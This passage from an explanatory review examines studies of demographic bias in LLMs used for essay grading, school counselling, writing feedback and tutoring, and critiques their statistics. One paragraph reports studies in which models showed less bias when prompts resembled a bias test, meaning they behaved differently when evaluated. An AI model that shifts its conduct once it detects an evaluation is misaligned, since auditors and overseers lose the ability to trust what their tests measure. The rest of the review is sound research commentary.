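Such a penalty is justified only if the assignment is meant to assess language, but Jadhav and colleagues told the models to grade only the content.

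A model may also handle some dialects less well without any stereotype about their speakers. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) paired texts in standard American English with texts of the same meaning in other dialects. Language models recognised the paired texts as equivalent, but their performance still differed by dialect. The differences built up over several stages, beginning with tokenization, which divides text into the units a model processes.

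A study of stereotypes by Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University won a best paper award at a conference on AI ethics in October 2026. It adapts the matched-guise technique from the 1960s, in which people rate recordings of one speaker using different accents. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing one meaning in four varieties of English: Standard American, African American Vernacular, Nigerian Standard and Nigerian Pidgin. Earlier research had compared only the two American varieties, which made it hard to tell a reaction to race from a reaction to a dialect's prestige.

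Ten open-weight models judged the writer of each sentence as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. The researchers measured how strongly each model linked the writer with words such as "reliable" and "shady", and found that models can associate dialects with stereotypes. These judgements were about housing, so they do not show that the models would grade a student's essay unfairly.

The method could still improve an audit of essay scores. In an interview in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (Smith, 2026), Abdullah explains that the bias lies in the probabilities a model assigns to words, and that ordinary tests of its final text will miss it. A grader might give both versions of an essay a 4, even if the probability of a 3 is 10% for one and 40% for the other. If 4 is the only other possible score, the expected scores are 3.9 and 3.6. An auditor with access to these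 probabilities can compare the expected scores and detect a difference that would change the grade only in borderline cases.

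## Counselling advice on students whose records are identical

Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, described invented students to six LLMs and changed only the words that identify the student's group. Because the auditor writes the records, a "low-income student" and an "affluent student" can have identical ones, and the auditor doesn't need an exam, human score or item response model to match them on ability. Vohra and Ravikiran matched job applicants the same way, by changing only their names, and tutoring audits such as *EduFair-Bench* (2026) also switch labels or names.

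### Fifteen labels and nine levels of information

The researchers wrote 900 descriptions, ten for each combination of nine levels of information and ten school decisions. The decisions included college counselling, course placement, discipline and the identification of gifted students. They paired each description with 15 labels: "a student" as the control, eight combinations of race and gender, four levels of wealth from low-income to affluent, and one label each for first-generation students and students from immigrant families.

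| Level of information | What the description contains |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Only the label and the decision |
| Context only | Background, without grades or evaluation |
| Vague positive | Praise without figures |
| Vague negative | Criticism without figures |
| Neutral metrics | Grade average of 2.5–3.0, attendance of 85–90% |
| Positive metrics | Grade average of 3.5–4.0, attendance of at least 94% |
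| Negative metrics | Grade average below 2.0, attendance below 80% |
| Contradictory (two levels) | Strong figures with critical comments, or weak figures with praise |

Prompted to act as a school counsellor with 15 years of experience, each model answered three multiple-choice questions about each description, one at a time, with a single letter. The letters stand for scores from 1 to 4. For example, the answers to one question about the student's future range from a job in the service industry (1) to a professional career (4). Each model gave 40,500 answers, for a total of 243,000. The measure of bias is the average score for a label minus the average score for the control.

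The models answered each question only once, at their default temperature, so some differences between answers are random. When the researchers repeated the minimal level five times with DeepSeek Chat, the correlation between runs was 0.89. They did not repeat runs for the other levels or models.

### Who gained and who lost

In six of the ten decision contexts, the three questions were consistent enough for the researchers to average them. Six contexts, nine levels and 14 labels make 756 combinations, of which 111 (14.7%) were flagged as significantly different from the control after correction for the false discovery rate. At most about six of these flags should be false. However, the 14 labels in each context and level share one set of control answers, so an unusual set can produce several flags at once, and the 111 flags are not separate findings.

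The clearest pattern concerned wealth. In graduation planning with minimal information, low-income students scored 0.59 below the control and affluent students 0.39 above it, a difference of almost one point on a scale that spans three points. In college counselling, the figures were −0.42 and +0.47. Low-income and working-class parents also received lower ratings for engagement with the school.

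Other gaps favoured groups that teachers often underestimate. When the models were given minimal information, African American girls scored 0.37 above the control in college counselling, about the same as Asian girls (0.36). The models also predicted more engagement from the parents of first-generation students. But immigrant students scored 0.34 below the control in gifted identification, and Hispanic boys scored below it in both gifted identification and extracurricular activities.

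When the criticism was vague, nearly every label raised the score. The increase was 0.56 for African American boys in gifted identification and 0.62 for Asian girls in graduation planning. Adamczyk and colleagues think the favourable gaps in college counselling probably reflect overcorrection during training, but they leave open what caused the effect under vague criticism.

The average gap, ignoring direction, was 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete metrics. For the four wealth labels it fell from 0.31 with minimal information to 0.08 with neutral metrics, and for the racial labels it fell from 0.15 to 0.06. As with the speaking scores, chance makes the average absolute gap positive even without bias. Each label has 180 answers in each context and level. If the answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.04 between two sets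 of that size, so some of the remaining 0.07 is probably noise.

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in emergency calls. Eleven models assigned one of five priority levels to invented calls that differed in a single demographic detail. The detail affected the priority when the seriousness of the incident was ambiguous, but had little effect when the facts of the call made it clear.

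### Differences between models

GPT-5.2 had the smallest average gaps, and only its gap for working-class students was significant. Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest penalties for low-income and working-class students and the largest advantage for affluent ones. Gemini Flash never scored a group below the control on average, and its scores for labelled students rose by 0.52 under vague criticism. DeepSeek Reasoner scored every racial group above the control, including white students, and its average gap was still +0.29 with neutral metrics, while the other models' gaps were close to zero.

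These averages can hide opposite effects, as happened with the placement model whose gaps cancelled out across exam bands. DeepSeek Chat's gap for low-income students averaged only −0.03 across six contexts and nine levels of information. That average could come from a large penalty when the record is empty and a bonus when it contains vague criticism. The averages for each level of information have the same weakness, because a penalty for low-income students offsets an advantage for affluent ones. A school choosing between models should look at the gap for each label at each level.

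### The control is a label too

Under vague criticism, all the racial groups scored above the unlabelled "a student". The eight race and gender groups together include almost all American students, so they cannot all be better than the average student. The models must be treating the unlabelled student differently.

A model may infer a student's group even when the prompt names none. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models to infer the race of people seeking advice. Without any cue, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 answered "White" for nearly everyone, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown". Models may therefore differ in whether they treat "a student" as White when the prompt doesn't state a race.

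Alternatively, any added detail might raise the score. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that the retrieval models used to rank job applicants could be as sensitive to non-demographic changes as to demographic ones. Adamczyk and colleagues did not include a placebo label, such as "a student who plays chess", to test for this.

Comparing labels directly with each other avoids the problem. The 0.98-point difference between affluent and low-income students in graduation planning does not depend on the control, so it is the most secure result in the study.

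### Whether more information really reduces the influence of the label

The following DIF interpretation is not part of the study. The decision is the item, the record is the matching variable and the label is the group. The gap between labels changes with the record, so the result resembles nonuniform DIF. However, the nine record levels are not strictly levels of a trait, because they differ both in how much information they contain and in how favourable it is. Only the negative, neutral and positive metrics form a scale from weaker to stronger students.

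Differences in averages also shrink near the ends of the scale, even if the label affects the model as much as before. A student with excellent grades may receive a 4 under almost any label, and one with very poor grades a 1. Advantages disappear first at the top, because no answer is higher than 4.

An ordinal logistic model can separate a weaker influence of the label from this effect of the scale. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, explain the idea for human ratings: a continuous position lies behind each answer, and cutpoints divide it into the available categories. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced. For an LLM, the continuous position is only a statistical device. With Y for the answer, the model is

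ln[P(Y > k) / P(Y ≤ k)] = β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG − τₖ, for k = 1, 2, 3.

Here G is 1 for the label and 0 for the control, τₖ is the cutpoint between answers k and k + 1, and R is 0 for a vague description and 1 for a detailed one. The gap in log-odds is β₂ with the vague description and β₂ + β₃ with the detailed one, so β₃ is the change in the gap, as in the binary regression that Suk and Han used. A review of *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* gives the same model for questionnaires, with the total score in place of R.

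In this invented example, the label has the same effect on vague descriptions and excellent records, but a weaker effect on average ones.

| Record | Label | Answers of 1 / 2 / 3 / 4, in % | Average | Gap in average | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Control | 12 / 38 / 38 / 12 | 2.50 | | |
| Vague | Low-income | 27 / 46 / 22 / 5 | 2.05 | −0.45 | −1.0 |
| Excellent grades | Control | 0 / 2 / 10 / 88 | 3.86 | | |
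| Excellent grades | Low-income | 1 / 4 / 22 / 73 | 3.68 | −0.18 | −1.0 |
| Average grades | Control | 12 / 38 / 38 / 12 | 2.50 | | |
| Average grades | Low-income | 17 / 43 / 32 / 8 | 2.32 | −0.18 | −0.4 |

Excellent and average grades both reduce the gap in the mean answer from 0.45 to 0.18 points, but only average grades reduce the gap in log-odds. With excellent grades, the odds of a 4 are 88 to 12 for the control and 73 to 27 for the low-income student, so they are about 2.7 times as high for the control. With the vague description, the odds of a 3 or 4 differ by the same factor. If a school acts only on answers of 4, 15 in every 100 low-income students with excellent grades lose a place because of the label.

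Comparing vague descriptions with excellent grades gives β₃ = 0, and comparing them with average grades gives β₃ = 0.6. With 180 independent answers for each label and level, a test would detect a β₃ of 0.6 only about 60% of the time, but pooling six contexts would make detection nearly certain. Adamczyk and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could run this analysis. They would need to account for correlation between answers, because every description appears under all 15 labels and goes to all six models.

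The model assumes that the label shifts the odds by the same factor at every cutpoint. This assumption often fails, so analysts should check it. In a comparison of Spanish and American answers to a questionnaire, *The equivalence of measures on the Connectedness to Nature Scale* reports that only three items met the assumption. The others needed a version of the model that lets the effect differ between cutpoints. A simpler first step is to report how many answers are at the end of the scale under each label, as *The As-If Machine* (2026) does in a study of attitudes to policy.

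The published averages give some evidence that the scale is not the whole explanation. On one question, the models rated whether a student's difficulties came from a lack of effort or from outside circumstances. With vague praise, they blamed immigrant students more than the control (−0.25), but with neutral metrics they blamed them less (+0.30). The reversal was almost the same for working-class students. The end of a scale can shrink a constant gap but cannot reverse it, so the label's influence here depended on the record. However, the researchers picked this as the clearest example from many comparisons.

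The fall in the wealth gap with neutral metrics is harder to interpret. Average grades should keep answers away from the ends of the scale, so the smaller gap suggests that the label mattered less. But the example description for this level states that teachers consider the student average, and one question asks about the student's potential on a scale that starts at "below average". This wording could lead a model to give the same middle answer every time. The groups' mean answers would then be equal, and the ordinal model would have almost nothing from which to estimate a gap. In that case, the probabilities of the four answer letters would be more informative, as they are for essay scores.

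### What a changed label can establish

Since the descriptions are otherwise identical, a difference beyond chance means the label changed the answer. Neither a poor matching variable nor a real difference in grades can explain it. This is stronger causal evidence than a comparison of real students can provide, but it applies only to the label as written, in prompts like these.

Changing a label does not capture the signals in students' own writing, from which GPT-4o could often infer their first language. None of the 15 labels combines wealth and race, as in "low-income Asian girl".

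School files rarely describe anyone as "an affluent student", and less direct cues can lead to different conclusions. Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to three models. They signalled race and gender through explicit labels, names or earlier conversations, and also signalled race through dialect. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, two cues produced significant racial differences in opposite directions. Of the single-cue results, 32.4% disagreed with the majority of cues on which race the model favoured. Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified Black users more than 99% of the time from explicit labels, but at most 36% of the time from names. An audit with explicit labels therefore tests how models respond to a much stronger signal than most of those in a real file.

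A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting aid. Racial disparities averaged $36 when the requests differed only in the name, and $121 when other details also varied, which made the audit less obvious. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that open models chose "they" more often and "he" less often when prompts resembled a gender-bias test. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values influence their answers, greatly reduced the bias by adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation. Without that note, most of the models showed little sign of suspecting a test. However, Vohra and Ravikiran disguised some of their comparisons and still found no significant racial gap.

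Adamczyk and colleagues did not check whether their models detected that they were being tested. A prompt that contains only "a low-income student" and a question looks more like a test than a full record does. If detecting the test suppressed the bias, the gaps should be smallest with such short prompts, but the wealth gaps were largest with them. Detection could still have contributed to the gaps that favour disadvantaged groups.

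More detail does not always make a model fairer, either. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added company descriptions and strict hiring limits to prompts on which models had seemed unbiased. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The added details concerned the employer, so they gave the models no better evidence of the candidates' ability. An instruction to accept only the top 10% may also have made gaps more visible, because a model that would otherwise interview nearly everyone has little room to favour any group.

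The results also go out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports that a model had a significantly different pattern of bias when called under the same identifier a year later.

### Whether a label is informative when the record is empty

Matching by design holds the record constant, but students with the same record can still differ in ability. Matching on a full record comes close to matching on ability. An empty record gives almost no information about ability, so a label can help predict the student's outcome. In the United States, for example, students from low-income families are less likely to complete college. A model that treats a question about a student's future as a request for a forecast could therefore be more accurate on average if it used the label.

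Kelley's formula, a standard result in psychometrics, shows how this works:

estimated ability = ρ × (ability shown by the record) + (1 − ρ) × (group average).

The reliability of the record, ρ, runs from 0 for an empty record to 1 for a perfect one. If two groups differ by half a standard deviation on average, the estimates for students with identical records differ by 0.5 standard deviations when ρ is 0 and by 0.05 when ρ is 0.9. A model that used labels this way would produce gaps that shrink as the record becomes more reliable, much like the wealth gaps. The formula does not explain why nearly every label raised the score under vague criticism, or why the judgement about effort changed direction.

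Even an accurate generalisation would be a poor basis for a placement. Suppose 60% of affluent students and 40% of low-income students are ready for an advanced course, the groups are equally large and the records are empty. A model that recommends every affluent student and no low-income student is right about 60% of students, compared with 50% for one that ignores the label and recommends everyone. But it rejects every low-income student who is ready and accepts the 40% of affluent students who are not. Using the label to improve accuracy therefore produces the most extreme DIF possible, because students who are ready are always recommended if they are affluent and never if they are low-income.

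The US Supreme Court rejected a similar use of group averages in Manhart, a 1978 employment case about pension contributions (text at Leagle). Women live longer on average, but the Court held that a true statement about a group does not justify disqualifying a member whom it does not fit. The ruling concerned sex discrimination at work and does not settle what a school may do about income. The objection to using group averages is stronger for placements in one respect, because a placement changes what the student goes on to learn, so a low recommendation can help produce the poor result it predicted.

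A school can also collect more information before deciding, an option the forced-choice prompt excluded. Recently arrived students often have the least information in their files, so a model that fills gaps with group averages will do so most often for them. The software could instead withhold a placement recommendation until the file contains recent work or a test result.

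## Writing feedback and tutoring, where some attributes may be relevant

Feedback on an essay has no single right answer. One teacher might correct the spelling in a draft and another might ask for more evidence, and both could be helping. An auditor can count how many students a model recommends for a course, but with feedback the auditor has to find something countable in the text. Some attributes, such as first language or a disability, may justify different teaching, so a difference between groups is not necessarily a fault.

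### Comments on the same essay under different labels

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, asked four LLMs for comments to help eighth-graders revise 600 persuasive essays. Half of the essays were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like landform on Mars is natural. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 3.

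As in the counselling audit, only the description of the student changed. One added sentence stated the student's race, gender, achievement, motivation or learning needs. The researchers compared most labels with an opposite, such as White, male or motivated. They compared "English language learner" and "learning disability" with a prompt that described no student. To find the words typical of each label, they proceeded as follows:

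1. Pool all the feedback that a model wrote under each of two prompts, and count every word.
2. Add each word's combined count from both pools to its count in each pool. This keeps the next step from producing infinite values when a word is missing from one pool.
3. Calculate the log-odds of the word in each pool, and subtract one from the other.
4. Divide the difference by its standard error to get z. Keep words that occur at least 30 times and have a z above 1.96 or below −1.96.
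5. Remove function words and words about the essay topic, merge near-synonyms, and list the top 20 words that were significant for more than one model.

Suppose "spelling" occurs 300 times in one pool of 100,000 words and 150 times in another. Step 2 turns these counts into 750 and 600 out of 300,000. The log-odds differ by 0.22, with a standard error of 0.055, so z is about 4.

This calculation treats every word as an independent observation, but a single comment can repeat "spelling" three times, so the real uncertainty is larger than calculated. An auditor who counts repeated runs on one learner as separate learners underestimates uncertainty in the same way. Requiring significance in more than one model reduces the risk of a false positive but does not remove it, because all four models received the same essays.

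Tan and colleagues then measured what percentage of the feedback's words came from each 20-word list. The table adds their estimated changes to the percentage for the unlabelled prompt.

| Label | No label | With the label | With the opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low achievement | 10.6 | 13.0 | 6.4 (high achievement) |
| English learner | 4.9 | 8.7 | |
| Learning disability | 3.3 | 6.6 | |
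| Black | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.7 | 3.7 | 2.0 (White) |
| Asian | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 (White) |
| Female | 6.1 | 6.7 | 5.7 (male) |
| Unmotivated | 5.8 | 10.1 | 6.8 (motivated) |

The increases are partly due to how the researchers chose the words. They picked words that were more common in feedback given under the label, then measured them in the same feedback. Choosing the words from feedback on half of the essays and measuring them in feedback on the other half would avoid this. The increases for race and gender would probably shrink the most, since only 24–38% of the words on those lists were the same for both essay topics, compared with 63–72% for the other labels.

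For English learners, the models wrote more about spelling, verbs and apostrophes and used words such as "evidence", "argument" and "counterargument" less often. They used "let's", "shorter" and "simpler" more often for students with a learning disability. For Black students, they used "powerful" and "systemic" more often and "evidence" and "grammar" less often. They used "love" and "empathy" more often for girls.

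Tan and colleagues conclude that the models praised several groups more and withheld criticism from them. Relative word frequencies alone can't fully establish that the models withheld criticism, because an extra sentence of praise makes "evidence" a smaller share of the words even if the advice about evidence stays the same. Counting the praising and critical comments separately would show whether the models criticized these groups less.

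The effects were smaller and less consistent when the researchers replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha or Juan. A school that never enters a student's race should therefore expect weaker shifts than those in the table.

### Gendered words inside the essay

In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) swapped the gendered words in 600 essays, so that, for example, a boy who wants to join the "Seagoing Cowboys" became a girl who wants to join the "Seagoing Cowgirls". In a second experiment, they left the essays unchanged and described the writer as John from a boys' school, Emily from a girls' school or Alex from a mixed school.

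To compare the feedback without choosing words to count, the researchers converted each response into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. They measured the distance between two embeddings as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is small when the texts have similar meanings. They then compared the average distance between two sets of feedback with the averages they got after shuffling the set labels 5,000 times.

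Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback of all six models by 0.26 to 0.29 standard deviations, but the reverse change had no significant effect by this measure. The description of the writer affected only three models: GPT-5 mini (0.20), GPT-4o mini (0.62) and Llama 3 8B (1.19).

An embedding distance can show that feedback changed but not whether the change matters. Feedback on the altered essay may repeat "cowgirls" and "she", which moves its embedding even if the student is treated no differently. But the same kind of repetition should occur when essays are altered in the opposite direction, which produced no shift, so repetition doesn't obviously explain the asymmetry.

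The test also seems to ignore which essay each response belongs to. Two rounds of GPT-5 mini feedback on the same unaltered essays had an average distance of 0.1610, compared with 0.1612 after shuffling. Responses to the same essay should be much closer together than responses to different essays, so the method appears to compare whole sets of feedback, which loses the main advantage of having two versions of each essay.

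Du and colleagues also read the feedback and report that the models gave boys more choice and girls more instructions. The figures for GPT-4o mini support this only weakly. Its score for language that supports the student's autonomy was 28.0 for boys, 27.1 for girls and 25.5 for students of unstated gender. Anyone who reads the gap between boys and girls as bias against girls would also have to explain the larger gap between girls and students of unstated gender.

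### Tutoring a simulated student

In a tutoring conversation, the student's replies also affect what the tutor does next. *EduFair-Bench* controls for this by having the same simulated student talk to every tutor. Llama 3.1 8B plays a struggling, unmotivated teenager who makes mistakes and asks for the answer. The question bank has 907 mathematics questions and up to 500 each in physics and chemistry. Conversations last at most ten turns.

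The prompt gives the tutor one fact about the student, with nine possible values: female or male, native-born or immigrant, English or another first language, and a low-income, middle-class or high-income family. In the main experiment, the simulated student's own prompt contains none of this. A second LLM, gpt-oss-120b, then judges each of the tutor's turns on five yes-or-no questions:

- Does the tutor recognise the student's mistake?
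- Does it give away the answer?
- Does it guide the student through a smaller step?
- Does it leave the student with a specific task?
- Does it soften its corrections?

The score for a conversation is the share of relevant turns with a yes. For each question in the bank, the researchers subtract one group's score from the other's. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks these differences by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the positive differences (W⁺) and of the negative ones (W⁻). The effect size is the rank-biserial correlation:

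r = (W⁺ − W⁻) / (W⁺ + W⁻).

If five questions give differences of 0.1, 0.2, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, their ranks by absolute size are 1 to 5, so W⁺ is 12, W⁻ is 3 and r is 0.6. An r of 1 means every difference favours the same group, and an r of 0 means the positive and negative ranks have equal sums.

The largest effect, −0.632, was for first language and the recognition of mistakes by a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model tutoring physics. About 82% of the rank total favoured one group, but the paper doesn't state which. The same tutor's effects for guided steps (0.233) and specific tasks (0.239) had the opposite sign, so it apparently recognised one group's mistakes more often but guided the other group more.

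Since r leaves out questions on which both groups have the same score, −0.632 does not show how often the tutor treated the groups differently. The same r could come from score differences on 400 questions or on 20. This effect is also the largest of 300, across five tutors, three subjects, four attributes and five measures. By a rough calculation, it would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 300 if the scores differed on about 50 or more questions, but the results tables don't report how many did.

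The 95% interval, from −0.912 to −0.352, is little help. The researchers describe their intervals as bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, but every interval in their tables extends 0.1 + 0.4|r| on either side of the estimate r, up to a maximum of 0.28. The same formula fits both GPT-5 mini, which tutored only 150 physics questions, and the models that tutored the full set. Real bootstrap intervals would be wider for the smaller sample. Until the researchers explain the pattern, the intervals are not good evidence of which effects are real.

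### What the tutor is told and what the student says

*EduFair-Bench* has a separate experiment on gender in which the simulated student also has an identity. The student's prompt and the tutor's prompt each independently state that the student is female or male, which gives four combinations. Score differences that depend on the gender in the tutor's prompt are due to the tutor, while those that depend on the gender in the student's prompt are due to the simulated student behaving differently.

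In the published results, 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject had a larger gap between girls and boys when the two prompts conflicted than when they agreed. For Qwen2.5 7B in mathematics, the average |r| rose from 0.073 to 0.238. The researchers take this as evidence that the tutors are a major source of the bias.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these figures. The numbers in the invented example below are the percentage of turns in which the tutor guides the student through a smaller step.

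| Student's prompt | Tutor's prompt | Tutor causes most of the gap | Student causes most of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | Female | 60 | 60 |
| Female | Male | 68 | 58 |
| Male | Female | 58 | 68 |
| Male | Male | 66 | 66 |

In both cases, the gap is 6 points when the prompts agree and 10 when they conflict. But in the first case, telling the tutor that the student is male adds 8 points whatever the student's prompt states. In the second, it subtracts 2 points, and the same statement in the student's prompt adds 8. A larger gap under conflict shows only that the two effects have opposite signs. To separate them, the researchers would need to report signed scores for all four combinations, which their design already provides.

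One experiment used only one name for each combination of gender and background (Michael, Jessica, Wei and Ji-Yoon), so a reaction to a particular name would look the same as a reaction to the group. The average effect on teaching was about 0.14 in physics and 0.07 in the other subjects.

### The judge as a source of bias

All five teaching measures depend on gpt-oss-120b, so a gap between groups could come from the judge as well as the tutor:

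measured gap = real gap + (judge's average error for group A − judge's average error for group B).

The judge's prompt includes an instruction to ignore the student's background, but the judge's ratings could still depend on it. The judge model was one of the nine LLM raters in Sachdeva and Boudol's study of hate speech, which found that LLMs differ from human raters in how sensitive they are to the group a comment targets. Rating hate speech differs greatly from judging a physics lesson, but the finding suggests that an LLM's ratings can depend on a group mentioned in the text.

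To check the judge, three education researchers labelled 180 tutor turns from 18 conversations without knowing what the tutor had been told about the student. Their agreement with each other on the five measures ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. The judge's agreement with them ranged from 0.79 to 1.00. This is good evidence that the judge usually applies the criteria as the researchers intended.

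The check also showed that the judge sometimes wrongly gave the tutor credit for a guiding question that the tutor had immediately answered itself. The researchers argue that this error affects both groups equally and so cannot create a gap between them, but they don't report agreement figures by group. Their argument holds only if tutors answer their own questions equally often for both groups.

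Suppose a tutor asks a guiding question in 70% of its turns with every group of students. It also answers its own question in 10% of all turns with native English speakers and 30% with other students. It therefore gives real guidance in 60% of turns with native speakers and 40% with the others. A judge that doesn't detect the tutor's answers would report 70% for both groups and miss the 20-point gap, even though it applies the same rule to everyone.

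The sample is too small to rule this out. If the 180 turns were spread evenly over nine student descriptions, each description would have 20 turns, from two conversations. If the judge agreed with humans on about 90% of turns, the difference in agreement between two descriptions would have a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points.

A better check would have people label several hundred turns for each group and then test whether the judge's errors depend on the group, as a rater-by-group term does. An auditor could also show the judge identical transcripts with different student descriptions added. The choice of human labelers also matters. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) points out that a judge can match the average of human ratings and still differ from every group of raters. For example, three researchers may think a correction has been softened when a student would find it condescending.

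*EduFair-Bench* also counts words, turns and questions, which does not require a judge. For the DeepSeek tutor in physics, the ratio of tutor words to student words had an average |r| of 0.222 across the four attributes, so at least some of this tutor's differences probably do not come from the judge.

### When a label could justify different help

So far, the comparison has been between students who should receive the same treatment. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that equal treatment is sometimes wrong. Under US law, for example, an employer that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rested on the assumption that a fair model treats groups alike. They therefore measure both whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should and whether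 it avoids doing so when it shouldn't.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models may fail tests of difference awareness because they follow the easier rule of treating everyone alike instead of working out whether a difference is relevant. If so, trying to fix an LLM tutor by telling it to ignore a student's background might remove help that the student needs.

Suppose an English learner twice writes "Yesterday I go" in a draft. An auditor would have to establish whether the student knows how to form the past tense. Extra grammar help could be justified if the student does not know the rule, but a student who knows it and made a slip only needs a reminder to proofread.

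Tan and colleagues did not measure this need. Their essays contained the same errors under every label, so the errors can't explain why the label "English language learner" raised the share of words from the label's list by 78%. A defender of the model could answer that the label helps explain the errors, because the same mistake is more likely to reflect a gap in knowledge if the writer is still learning English.

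That defence is reasonable until the tutor checks whether the student knows the rule. Suppose that, among students with these two errors, 70% of English learners and 30% of other students do not know the rule. The tutor checks by asking the student to correct a few sentences. Students who know the rule pass 90% of the time, and those who don't pass 5% of the time. If a second check is independent of the first, the chance that a student does not know the rule is as follows.

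| Evidence | English learner | Other student |
|---|---|---|
| Only the draft | 70% | 30% |
| Passed one check | 11% | 2% |
| Failed one check | 96% | 80% |
| Passed two checks | under 1% | under 1% |
| Failed two checks | over 99% | 97% |

When only the draft is available, the label changes the estimate by 40 points. After two checks with the same result, the label changes the estimate by at most about 2 points. The label still has some value when the results are mixed, but a third check would be better than an assumption about the group.

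In DIF terms, Y = 1 now means that the tutor explains the rule, and the matching variable is the student's measured command of the past tense. As in the retention study, someone has to justify the choice of matching variable before the audit. The tutor is responding to the need if learners and other students with the same results receive the explanation equally often, and to the label if learners still receive it more often.

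The kind of help that suits a student can also differ between learners. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026) notes that language learners pass through stages over long periods, while LLMs tend to rewrite a faulty sentence immediately, often without prompting the learner to repair it or explaining the rule. A difference in stage could therefore justify giving one learner a hint and another an explanation. But the label "English language learner" doesn't identify a student's stage, because it covers both beginners and nearly fluent students.

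Differences in each type of comment also need their own justification. A student who struggles with verb tenses may need more grammar help, but not less advice about evidence. An auditor should therefore match students on grammar when testing the grammar comments, and on the quality of their arguments when testing the comments about evidence. Similarly, a support plan for a student with a learning disability might call for instructions in short steps, but that would not justify an easier assignment.

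### Personalisation and stereotypes

Supporters of personalisation argue that good teachers adapt to their students. Tan and colleagues write that a teaching approach that varies with the student may be better than "pedagogical 'blindness'", if developers make it explicit and take responsibility for it. They also cite surveys in which teachers want AI tools to respond to students' cultures. A tutor with no information about a student has to start with generic help, and a label describing the student could make its first attempt more useful.

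The opposing argument is that a label replaces evidence about the student with a generalisation. Tan (2026), in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, contrasts teachers, who apply their knowledge of each student case by case, with models that apply the same pattern to every student with a given label. This contrast may be too favourable to teachers, since the research that Tan and colleagues review finds that teachers also overpraise minority students and withhold criticism from them.

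The word lists strengthen the objection, because seven of the words typical of feedback for Hispanic students, including "English", "vocabulary" and "verb", are also on the list for English learners. The prompt stated only that the student was Hispanic or Latino, and many such students grew up speaking English. Here the label led the model to assume a language need that the prompt had not mentioned.

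Models may also adapt too little to the work itself. Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, sorted comments on university essays into seven types, such as praise, mistakes and the requirements of the task. In the composition course, task requirements made up 30% of the teacher's comments to weaker writers and 18% of those to stronger writers, while praise made up 27% and 42%, respectively. Of six models given the same essays, four used one type of comment at different rates for weaker and stronger writers, and the other two showed no difference on any type.

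Together, the two results suggest a poor form of personalisation, in which a sentence about the student affects the feedback more than the student's writing does. However, one teacher's practice is not a standard for everyone, and only one of these models also appears in the study of labels.

A teacher can avoid much of this by describing the need directly. Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race*, reports that Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas, might tell her own AI writing coach that a student usually writes one to three sentences and that the goal is four to five, instead of describing the student's background. An auditor can run such a prompt with and without the words "English language learner". Since the prompt already states the need and the goal, a consistent change in the feedback would show that the model had added its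 own assumption.

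## When learners are matched on the model's own estimate of their ability

Matching learners on a tutoring system's own estimate of their ability can make an unfair tutor look fair if the estimate is biased. An auditor without an outside test may still want to use the estimate, because testing each student takes time and the software usually has an estimate already, which covers every learner and concerns the right skill.

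### A tutor that passes the wrong audit

In this constructed case, an LLM tutor first reads a learner's work and rates the learner "ready" or "not ready". It then offers advanced work to 80% of the learners it rated ready and 20% of the others, regardless of group. Among skilled learners, it rates 90% of the reference group ready but 70% of the focal group. Among unskilled learners, it rates 10% of each group ready.

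The table assumes 1,000 learners in each group, half of them skilled.

| Learners compared | Reference: offered / all | Focal: offered / all | Share offered | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated ready | 400 / 500 | 320 / 400 | 80% and 80% | 1 |
| Rated not ready | 100 / 500 | 120 / 600 | 20% and 20% | 1 |
| Skilled | 370 / 500 | 310 / 500 | 74% and 62% | 1.74 |
| Unskilled | 130 / 500 | 130 / 500 | 26% and 26% | 1 |

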